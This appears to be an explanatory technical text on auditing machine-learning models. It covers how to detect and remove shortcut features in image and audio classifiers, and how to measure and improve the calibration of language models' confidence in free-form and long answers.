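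A probe could nevertheless predict the patient's sex about equally well from both networks, with an AUC of 0.924 for the skewed version and 0.909 for the balanced one. With a different network design, the AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.758, still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Sex affects the shape of the chest, so a network may well encode sex whether or not it uses that information to decide who is ill.

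Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encoded sex from the skewed networks, and classification performance did not change. The networks may still have used sex, because the same information can remain in other directions.

### Paired edits

A more direct test is to change only the suspected feature in the input. For example, the pneumonia network gives a score of 0.82 to a scan from hospital B that has a printed marker in the corner. The auditor paints over the marker with texture copied from the background, and the score falls to 0.55. She then makes a sham edit, painting over an equally large patch in another corner of the original scan in the same way, and the score falls to 0.78.

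| Version of the scan | Score | Change | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | – | Ill |
| Marker removed | 0.55 | −0.27 | Ill |
| Sham edit | 0.78 | −0.04 | Ill |

Painting over any patch lowers the score by about 0.04, perhaps because the network was not trained on painted scans. The marker accounts for the remaining drop of 0.23. The network classifies the patient as ill in all three versions, so its error rate would not reveal the effect.

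The size of a drop in probability depends on the starting score, so the auditor should also report the change in odds. The odds of illness after the sham edit are about 2.9 times the odds after the marker is removed. If the marker has the same effect on other scans, adding it to one with a score of 0.40 would raise the score to 0.66 and change the diagnosis, while removing it from one with a score of 0.99 would lower the score only to 0.97.

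She can edit the suspect in three ways:

- **Removing** it shows whether the score depends on its presence.
- **Adding** it to scans that never had it shows whether it is enough to raise the score. If removing the marker lowers scores and adding it raises them, damage from the editing is an unlikely explanation.
- **Swapping** it for the marker of another hospital shows whether the network responds to any marker or to a particular one.

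A result from one scan could be a fluke, so the auditor should test many. Suppose she edits 200 scans and, for each one, subtracts the sham effect from the effect of removing the marker. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard error of about 0.007. She should also try more than one sham. If the marker's location were no more important than the others, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that removing the marker had a larger effect than painting over any of 19 randomly chosen patches.

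Removing a blank patch is an imperfect control for removing a block of bright letters, because removing anything bright may disturb the network. A better control would remove something equally bright but unrelated to the diagnosis, such as the technician's initials.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) is the best-known medical example that combines both stages. It examines networks for detecting COVID-19 that lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Scans with and without the disease often came from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. Attribution maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality markers, which are letters that identify the patient's left or right side.

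The researchers also trained a generative network to turn scans without COVID-19 into scans that looked like the positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the markers too, which confirmed that the markers differed between the two kinds of scan. But neither this result nor the bright spots in the corners of the heat maps established whether the markers mattered to the classifier's prediction. To test that, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative scans and compared the effect on the classifier's output with that of swapping random patches. Swapping the markers had an unusually large effect.

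Edits guided by heat maps are less precise. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) divided images into 256 squares and covered the 32 that their method linked most strongly to either the task or a shortcut. Covering task squares reduced accuracy more than covering random squares in almost every dataset and network. Results were weaker for the shortcut squares. Covering them often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but the gap between the best and worst groups of images shrank in some cases and grew in others. The researchers do not consider the test conclusive, partly because covered images differ from anything the network has seen.

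A paired edit can show that the network uses a feature, but not that using it is a mistake. At hospital B, the marker may be real evidence about the patient. Relying on it does harm at a hospital that prints the same marker on every scan, because a patient who should get a probability of about 0.6 would get 0.82.

### When the suspect cannot be edited

An auditor cannot paint over a patient's sex or age, but can compare groups of real cases instead. A worst-group test divides the test set by both the label and the suspected feature, then reports the lowest accuracy in any group. For the marker, the four groups would be ill patients and healthy patients, each with and without it. A network that relies on the marker should do worst on ill patients without it and healthy patients with it.

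The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, but most training pictures show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. In the version that Achara and colleagues built in 2026, 98% of the training pictures followed this pattern, while the test pictures were evenly divided among the four combinations of bird and background. One network, a Vision Transformer, was 42 percentage points more accurate on its best combination than on its worst. The gap was 6 points after training on balanced data.

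The researchers first tried a milder version with 500 exceptions to the pattern and found hardly any difference between groups. The strong association in the data was not enough to make the network depend on the pattern.

Ordinary validation can miss a network's reliance on a shortcut. One network in Delzer and Bender's study looked for breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals. In 98% of the training and validation images, the hospital matched the diagnosis. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on the validation images. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3% on average and 9.2% in the worst group.

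Worst-group accuracy, like any error rate, misses changes in scores that don't change a diagnosis, such as when the marker moves scores from 0.55 to 0.82. The auditor should therefore also check calibration within each group, as she would for the hidden groups described earlier. Groups can also differ in ways other than the marker. For example, ill patients without a marker may have a milder illness that is harder to see, in which case even a network that ignores the marker would do worse on them.

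A second network can help separate these explanations. Bolaños and colleagues trained one version of an audio classifier on clips in which the target sound occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter, and a second version on clips without the extra sound. They tested both versions on both kinds of clip. The clips of other classes were identical in the two tests, but the clips of the target sound were different recordings, so one set could be harder. The results for the version trained without the extra sound show how much harder it was. The table gives the drop in recall, averaged over target and other clips, from the test with the extra sound to the test without it.

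| Target and extra sound | Drop if trained with extra sound | Drop if trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 points | −9.8 | 17.3 |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 |

Bolaños and colleagues used only the first column of drops and concluded that the classifier had learned every shortcut except the clock. The comparison with the second version strengthens the result for applause, since the clips with laughter were harder for a classifier that had not learned to use the laughter. It weakens the result for birds, because about half of that drop also occurs without the shortcut, and with around 50 target clips in each test, the rest could be due to chance. The search for concepts identified the extra sound in three of the four cases,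 but for birds it produced only "continuous sound".

For features that are spread across an image, Achara and colleagues' 2025 method, OSCAR, compares heat maps from three networks: the one under audit, a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the sensitive feature, such as sex. For each network, OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance. To test whether the same regions matter to the audited network and the sex network, beyond what the reference network explains, it predicts each of their rankings from the reference ranking and correlates what is left over.

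On the chest X-rays, this partial correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for the skewed networks, depending on the design and the regions. Unlike the probe, it tracked the change in the training data, falling as the researchers added patients who broke the pattern. The regions involved were spread over much of the chest, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow.

The researchers then tested whether the regions mattered to the output by reducing their weight inside the network and increasing the weight of regions linked to the task. For a network that predicted hair colour from faces, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the weights to the wrong places as a control, accuracy in that group stayed at 21% on average. For the chest X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% with one design and lowered it by about a point with the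 other. The evidence that those regions drive the prediction is therefore much weaker for X-rays than for faces. OSCAR needs a record of each patient's sex and two extra networks, so it tests a shortcut that the auditor already suspects.

### Does good calibration go with shortcuts?

Bihani and Rayz claim that better calibrated language models rely more on shortcuts. They combined two of the searches described above, using five models on eight tasks. They used integrated gradients to find the three words that contributed most to each prediction. If any of these was also among the top 5% of words by local mutual information with the predicted label, they counted the prediction as "shortcut-cued".

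This procedure flags possible shortcuts without testing them, so it also flags legitimate evidence such as "awesome". Other flagged words do mislead, as when one model classified a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news, apparently because of "oil". The share of predictions flagged includes both kinds of case, so it does not show how many rely on shortcuts.

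The published figures also do not support the claim about calibration. If the claim were right, models with a higher share of flagged predictions would tend to have a lower ECE.

| Task | Flagged predictions | ECE | Correlation across the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (COLA) | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 | −0.74 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 | −0.42 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 | −0.31 |
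| Irony in tweets | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 | 0.21 |
| Emotion in tweets | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 | 0.24 |
| Hate in tweets | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 | 0.32 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 | 0.40 |
| News topic (AG News) | 92–97% | 0.01 | None (ECE does not vary) |

The correlation is negative for three tasks and positive for four. With only five models per task, none of these values is strong evidence alone, but together they show no consistent direction. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between the average share and the average ECE is about 0.14, which doesn't support the claim either.

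Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion mainly on a different measure, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) divided by the share of flagged predictions. They read a low value as heavy reliance on shortcuts, but it can also mean that the model is inaccurate. On the irony task, BERT and RoBERTa are the best calibrated models and have the lowest values. Multiplying these values by the share of flagged predictions gives F1 scores of about 0.39 for BERT and 0.34 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the other three models. BERT also has the smallest share of flagged predictions of the five. These two models had barely learned the task, and a model that stays close to the overall rate of irony can easily be better calibrated than one that makes confident mistakes.

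The study does support the narrower conclusion that a model can have an ECE of 0.01 on a test set while most of its predictions rely on a few words associated with the label. ECE does not measure whether those words would still predict the label in other data. Finding out how many of the flagged predictions depend on accidental cues would require replacing the flagged words, replacing other words as a control, and comparing the changes in confidence.

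### Removing a shortcut

Once the tests have confirmed a shortcut, the developers can try to remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five methods, all applied to networks that had already learned one:

- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction of the misleading feature in the activations and removes it.
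- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- **CFKD** generates altered images that change the network's decision and asks an expert whether the correct label has changed too. Where it has not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, when the first four methods had correct group labels.

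| Task and misleading feature | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer; hospital's stain | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer; stain linked to one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
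| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the study's nine comparisons. Bender is one of its developers, and the study replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD's advantage may be smaller in practice. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the networks already classified almost perfectly. In most datasets it had only eight images per group.

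How well a correction works depends on the labels as well as the method. When Delzer and Bender used the groups that SpRAy had found in the follicle images, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than with no correction. Choosing the best settings was also unreliable, because most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group.

Removing one shortcut can lead the network to rely on another. Training reinforces any cue that predicts the label, so a network that can no longer use the printed marker may use the bright border that the same machines leave. The border may have had little influence before the correction because it added no information beyond the marker. In the earlier example of an output capped at 1, removing either cue alone changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. She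 should therefore edit suspected cues together as well as separately, especially when they come from the same machine or hospital.

Real datasets contain plenty of other features that a network could use as shortcuts instead. In the tissue images, removing the difference in stain would have left the black bars that occurred only with healthy tissue. After a correction, auditors should therefore search for other shortcuts, not just repeat the test that the network failed.

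Developers also need to recheck the scores' calibration. If the network used the marker to tell hospitals A and B apart, removing it can raise the Brier score on their pooled patients by up to 0.0225, the grouping loss calculated earlier. Developers who judge the correction by its Brier score at A and B will therefore tend to reject it, so they need test scans from a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the illness.

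## Getting a probability from a free-form answer

The pneumonia network gave each scan a score for a known label, so the auditor could read its confidence directly. A language model that answers an open question has no fixed list of labels, so the auditor has to construct a probability for its answer before checking calibration.

### Four sources of confidence

The four usual sources need different access to the model, and their probabilities refer to different events.

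| Source | Access needed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Probabilities of all tokens in the answer | The model writes exactly these words |
| P(True) | Probability of one next token | The proposed answer is correct |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Nominally, the answer is correct |
| Sampled confidence | Text only, with many answers per question | Another answer would mean the same |

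An answer's sequence probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the three wordings of "Paris" in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15. The model names Paris 90% of the time, but an auditor who got the least likely wording would record a confidence of 0.15.

Long answers get low sequence probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. A common remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. But the geometric mean is not the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason for it to match the model's accuracy. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*,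 also compute such measures on the first token alone and on the text before a closing bracket, to exclude anything the model adds after its answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The model answers a question, then is shown the question with its answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". The researchers tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. It worked better in larger models and when the prompt also showed several of the model's other answers to the same question. Models often rated their own answers as too plausible.

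Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before producing an answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They called this probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". After training on trivia questions, a model's predictions partly separated the mathematics and programming questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

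P(IK) estimates how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, while P(True) estimates how likely one particular answer is to be correct. If six of a model's ten answers to a question are right, the ideal P(IK) is 0.6, but the ideal P(True) is 1 for each of the six and 0 for each of the other four. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason before they answer. Confidence given before the reasoning should match how often the model answers the question correctly, and confidence given afterwards should match whether this answer is right. An auditor therefore has to know whether the model gave its confidence before or after reasoning.

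Stated confidence is the easiest source to use, since it takes one extra line in the prompt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses three formats: a number between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, a digit from 0 to 9, and a choice of low, medium or high. Only the decimal is already a probability. To convert a digit or a label such as "high" into one, the auditor has to measure how often answers given that rating are right on graded questions. In multiple-choice tests, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the likelihood of every option, which also shows how a model divides its confidence among the options it doesn't choose.

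The confidence a model states can be partly random. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, examined a small Llama model trained with earlier methods to state its confidence. The model gave different numbers with answers that meant the same thing, and even for one fixed answer, it assigned substantial probability to several numbers. An auditor should therefore average the stated confidence over several answers or report how much it varies.

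Sampled confidence requires no such report from the model, because the auditor counts how often the model's answers agree. But a model that repeats the same misconception every time has a sampled confidence of 1 and is always wrong. The auditor can only find out whether agreement is a good guide to accuracy by grading the answers.

### Semantic entropy

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping a model's answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues popularized the idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They were looking for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant in one attempt and the wrong one in the next.

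Their method puts two answers in the same semantic class if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the classes:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If eight say Paris and two say Lyon, it is 0.50. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. The standard version weights the answers by their sequence probabilities, but a version that only counts them worked about as well.

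The researchers tested six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. They scored each method by its AUC, here the probability that it gives a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. A classifier trained to predict mistakes from the model's internal state scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from another dataset.

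This result was less favourable to P(True) than the original one, but P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking may not hold for much stronger models. The AUC also does not measure calibration, since halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues note that semantic entropy cannot catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

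An auditor has to convert semantic entropy to a probability before measuring calibration. Yu and colleagues use exp(−entropy). For the eight answers of Paris and two of Lyon, this gives a confidence of 0.61, although the largest class has a share of 0.80. The converted value can never exceed the largest share, so using one or the other as the confidence can give different calibration errors for the same answers.

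In their tests of three newer models on four datasets, before any extra training, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.84, much as in the original study, so it was still useful for ranking answers. But the converted scores were far from calibrated, with an average ECE between 0.17 and 0.26.

### From repeated answers to a calibration error

To measure the calibration of sampled confidence, the auditor takes these steps:

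1. Fix the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.
2. Draw a set number of answers to each question, each in a fresh conversation.
3. Merge answers that mean the same into semantic classes.
4. Choose the largest class as the model's answer and record its share as the confidence.
5. Grade that class against the correct answer.
6. Compare confidence with accuracy over all the questions, using a reliability diagram and the ECE.

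Calibration error is measured over a set of questions, because each question has only one grade. Fifty answers to one question count as one test case, so a bootstrap should resample whole questions.

Sampling more answers per question makes each confidence less noisy. If a model's most common answer has a true share of 0.80, its measured share has a standard error of 0.13 with ten answers and 0.06 with fifty. With ten answers, about one such question in nine will get the same answer every time, and so a confidence of 1. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore look overconfident at the highest confidences.

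The fourth step assumes that users get the most common of many answers. If they get a single answer, the auditor should grade that one and use the share of other sampled answers that agree with it as its probability. The procedure also assumes that an answer makes only one claim, but a biography or a report makes several.

### The bias from reusing answers

If the auditor uses the same answers to choose the largest class and to measure its share, the confidence will be too high on average. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers and the auditor samples ten. The counts will be exactly five and five 25% of the time. In every other case the larger class has a share above 0.5, so its share averages 0.62 across all samples. If each answer has a 50% chance of being the right one, the auditor's choice will be right half the time, and a calibrated model will look overconfident by 12 percentage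 points.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a held-out estimator that avoids this. The auditor uses one batch of answers to choose the largest class, then measures that class's share in a separate batch. On average, this share equals the true probability of the chosen answer but underestimates that of the model's most common answer, because the two are sometimes different.

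The table shows the average results for a model that gives only two answers, with ten answers in each batch.

| True share of the most common answer | Reusing the same answers | Held-out estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

An estimator that gives a lower measured calibration error is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose every question has a 60/40 split, and the chosen answer is right on 40% of questions whichever of the two it is. The true overconfidence is 20 points, but reusing the answers gives 24.7 and the held-out method gives 14.7. The held-out method makes the model look better calibrated, but it is off by 5.3 points, compared with 4.7 for reusing the answers. When a model is overconfident, any method that lowers its scores slightly will reduce the measured error, even subtracting 0.05 from every score.

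Wang and colleagues prove that this happens for a range of questions. Their result depends on the margin, the difference in probability between a model's two most common answers. With 50 answers per question, and nearly all the probability on those two:

- If the margin is below about 0.09, the held-out method gives a lower ECE and is closer to the true value.
- If it is between about 0.09 and 0.20, the held-out method still gives a lower ECE but is farther from the true value.
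- If it is larger, the two methods give almost the same result.

These results assume that the model is overconfident. For an underconfident model, the lower scores from the held-out method would increase the measured error. An auditor should therefore choose the estimator before seeing the results. The held-out method is better for scoring the selected answer.

### Five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), PopQA (questions about obscure people and things), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). They drew 50 answers per question and had GPT-5.4 sort them by meaning. To compute the held-out estimate, they repeatedly split the 50 answers in half and averaged the results. They also asked the model to state its confidence with each answer and averaged the 50 numbers. The table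 gives the results for SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, reused answers | ECE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

The held-out ECE was lower than the ECE from reused answers in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but by at most 0.02, while the ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.69. With 50 answers per question, the choice between the two methods affected the ECE far less than the models' overconfidence did.

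On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to give the same answer each time, even when that answer was wrong. Its mean sampled confidence was 0.835, but its accuracy was 0.482. The difference of 0.353 equals its ECE, so the model was overconfident at practically every confidence level.

Humanity's Last Exam gave the worst results. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 21%, and even the held-out ECE was between 0.44 and 0.67.

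Sampled confidence had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were Claude on SimpleQA, Claude on PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA, and the last was practically a tie. Part of the advantage may come from the method, since Wang and colleagues recorded a stated confidence of 100% whenever they could not find a number in the answer. They also compared the sources only by ECE, which does not measure how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones.

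Sampling is more useful for testing whether a model's answers are stable than for checking the confidence it reports. Some argue that sampled confidence gives auditors an outside reference for those reports, but measuring the calibration of either requires graded answers, and an auditor who has those can check the reports directly.

### Why base models may be calibrated over meanings

The commercial models had all gone through further training after learning to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models, which have had no such further training, should often have calibrated sampled confidence, even though nobody trained them for it.

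Their argument extends the earlier result that a network is calibrated when no relabelling of its scores would lower its loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most common meaning but is right on only 60% of such questions. Multiplying the probability of every wording of that meaning by 0.64, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower its confidence to 60% and reduce its average log-loss by about 0.023 per question. Training to minimise the log-loss should produce such an improvement if it is easy to learn.

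A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, it has to adjust the probability of the first token before the rest of the answer exists. It can do this only if it can already estimate how likely its answer is to end up with each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration where a model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't determine which answer is right.

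They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no change of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a small addition to the model could make the change if the model can estimate these probabilities as it writes. They only assume that training finds every easy improvement.

To test the predictions, the researchers ran over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples, and the researchers drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. They asked for three styles of response: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought (for mathematics only).

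Base models were well calibrated in nearly all experiments with short answers or full sentences. The small models were less accurate than the large ones but about as well calibrated. Answering in full sentences did not spoil calibration, which supports the idea that calibration concerns meanings rather than particular wordings.

A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. It added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen base models and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration was good where this prediction was easy and poor where it was hard. This fits the theory, but the experiment covered only one model family and one dataset, and most of the hard cases involved chain-of-thought reasoning, which may impair calibration for other reasons.

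### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Many of the instruction-tuned models in the same experiments were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Rewarding correct answers during training makes this likely. Suppose two answers to a question have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. A model that always gives the likelier one gets an average reward of 0.60, while a calibrated model, which gives each answer as often as it is right, gets only 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Training therefore favours a sampled confidence of 1 in an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

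The type of tuning affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example conversations, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. Fine-tuning on examples uses the log-loss, like the original training, and that version stayed better calibrated than the preference-trained one, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison covers a single model, but Moore and colleagues also found that instruction tuning significantly degraded calibration in a study of 30 base and tuned models. They used token probabilities as the confidence, so the effect is not limited to confidence estimated by sampling.

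Kadavath and colleagues reported that a simple temperature adjustment made tuned models fairly well calibrated on several tests. But most of their results for tuned models came from questions with fixed answer choices, where changing the temperature does not change which option is most likely.

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the correct answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The sampled confidence in the most common answer is 0.60, but that answer is correct. If this happens on most problems, the accuracy of the most common answer is close to 100%, far above the confidence.

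This fits the theory, because a model that needs to work through a problem cannot predict its final answer from the question alone. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct, so an auditor cannot assume that reasoning always shifts confidence in the same direction.

### How the settings change the result

The rule for merging answers can change a confidence as much as the model does. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Their method wrongly flagged the model as uncertain because it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers. Suppose six of ten answers give the full date, three give only "1998", and one gives 1999. The confidence is 0.6 if the auditor counts the full date and the year as different answers and 0.9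 if she merges them.

The rule for merging answers should match the grading. If the grader accepts the year alone, a full date and the year alone belong in the same class. If the question requires the full date, merging them would put right and wrong answers in one class.

The order of the answers can also affect how they are grouped. Yu and colleagues compare each new answer with the first member of each existing class and add it to the first class that matches. Suppose a lenient judge treats "1998" as equivalent to both "October 1998" and "November 1998", but does not treat those two as equivalent to each other. All three answers join one class if "1998" comes first, but "November 1998" forms its own class if "October 1998" comes first. An auditor can shuffle the answers to see whether the result changes. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid much of this problem on mathematics questions by extracting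 the final number or expression and comparing it directly. For other questions they use a language model as the judge, which can make mistakes.

Temperature changes the confidence even more directly. Suppose a model's first token decides between two answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. These probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time and its sampled confidence approaches 1, regardless of its accuracy.

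Lowering the temperature can also change which meaning is most common. Suppose one answer has three wordings that begin with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, and another answer has one wording with a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the first answer leads by 0.6 to 0.4. At 0.5, the second leads by 0.57 to 0.43, because low temperatures favour the most likely wording. Temperature scaling can therefore change free-form answers as well as the confidence in them, unlike in the image classifiers.

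The prompt determines which task the audit measures calibration on. Kadavath and colleagues found that solved examples improved calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues included them in all their experiments. A base model that does well with five examples may do worse with only the question. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect their prediction to fail on questions that differ from the training text in important ways. They name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often repeats the wrong answer.

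An auditor should sample answers using the same prompt and temperature that the system will have in use. If that temperature is zero, she can take the system's single answer, then sample more answers at a higher temperature and use the share that agree with it as its score. This score is not the probability that the system will repeat the answer. She should tune the higher temperature on separate questions. The report should state the prompt, the temperatures, the number of answers sampled, and the rule for deciding which answers count as the same.

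### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence estimates, for example by training the number it states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a method, ReDoubt, that first trains a model for accuracy and then rewards its stated confidence with a version of the log-loss, a proper scoring rule. *CALIBER* trains both the confidence a model states before reasoning and the confidence it states after. It compares the first with the results of a group of attempts at the question, and the second with the result of the single attempt it follows.

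Yu and colleagues train a model's answers, rather than its stated probability, so that agreement among answers to the same question becomes a better sign of correctness. A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the model keeps repeating it. Their method, CSR, adds a second reward that is higher for right answers that agree with the model's other answers and for wrong answers that disagree with them.

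For example, suppose five of eight answers are right and the other three give the same wrong answer. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven, so its second reward is 4/7, or 0.57. Each wrong answer disagrees with five of the other seven and gets 0.71. If the three wrong answers all differed, each would get 1. Because wrong answers can get a higher second reward than right ones, the second reward alone would not make a model accurate. Yu and colleagues keep the reward for correctness and increase the weight of the second reward as training proceeds.

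They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. The table shows the average ECE, with two methods that train stated confidence, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, for comparison.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
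| Rewarding Doubt (stated confidence) | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| CSR (agreement among answers) | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

CSR also raised the average AUC by 0.06 to 0.09 over the starting models, and accuracy fell by at most about two points on any dataset. However, on HotpotQA the Llama model reached 27.0% accuracy with CSR, compared with 30.8% after training for correctness alone.

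Rewarding correctness alone hardly changed the average ECE. The theory might suggest a larger effect, but the Llama model, at least, had already been instruction-tuned, which may have caused much of the damage to its calibration.

CSR's advantage over Rewarding Doubt is clear for Llama but small for Qwen and negligible for Mistral. The comparison also mixes two sources of confidence, since CSR's scores come from semantic entropy over several answers, while the two rival methods use the model's stated confidence. A developer who can sample only one answer per question would still need a stated confidence or P(True), and would have to test separately whether that number depends on the answer at all.

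## Scoring long answers and multi-step tasks

A language model writing a biography may give the right birthplace, the wrong university and a vague sentence about the person's influence. A single probability for the whole text can't show which parts to doubt. It is also ambiguous, because it could mean the probability that every statement is right, that most are, or that the main point is. The same problems arise with agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing a bug in a program.

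### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual approach is to measure calibration over the separate claims in an answer:

1. Split each answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Attach a confidence to each claim. This can be a number that the model states, or the share of other sampled answers that make the same claim.
3. Check each claim against a reliable source.
4. Pool the claims from all the answers and compare confidence with accuracy, using a reliability diagram and the ECE.

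The score depends on the rule for splitting text into claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three (the medal, the event and the date). If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores zero out of one as a single claim and two out of three as three claims. The paper cites averages of 20.2 claims per biography with one splitting method and 32.9 with another. A language model usually does the splitting, and *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that this step can add claims that aren't in the text or leave out some of its false ones.

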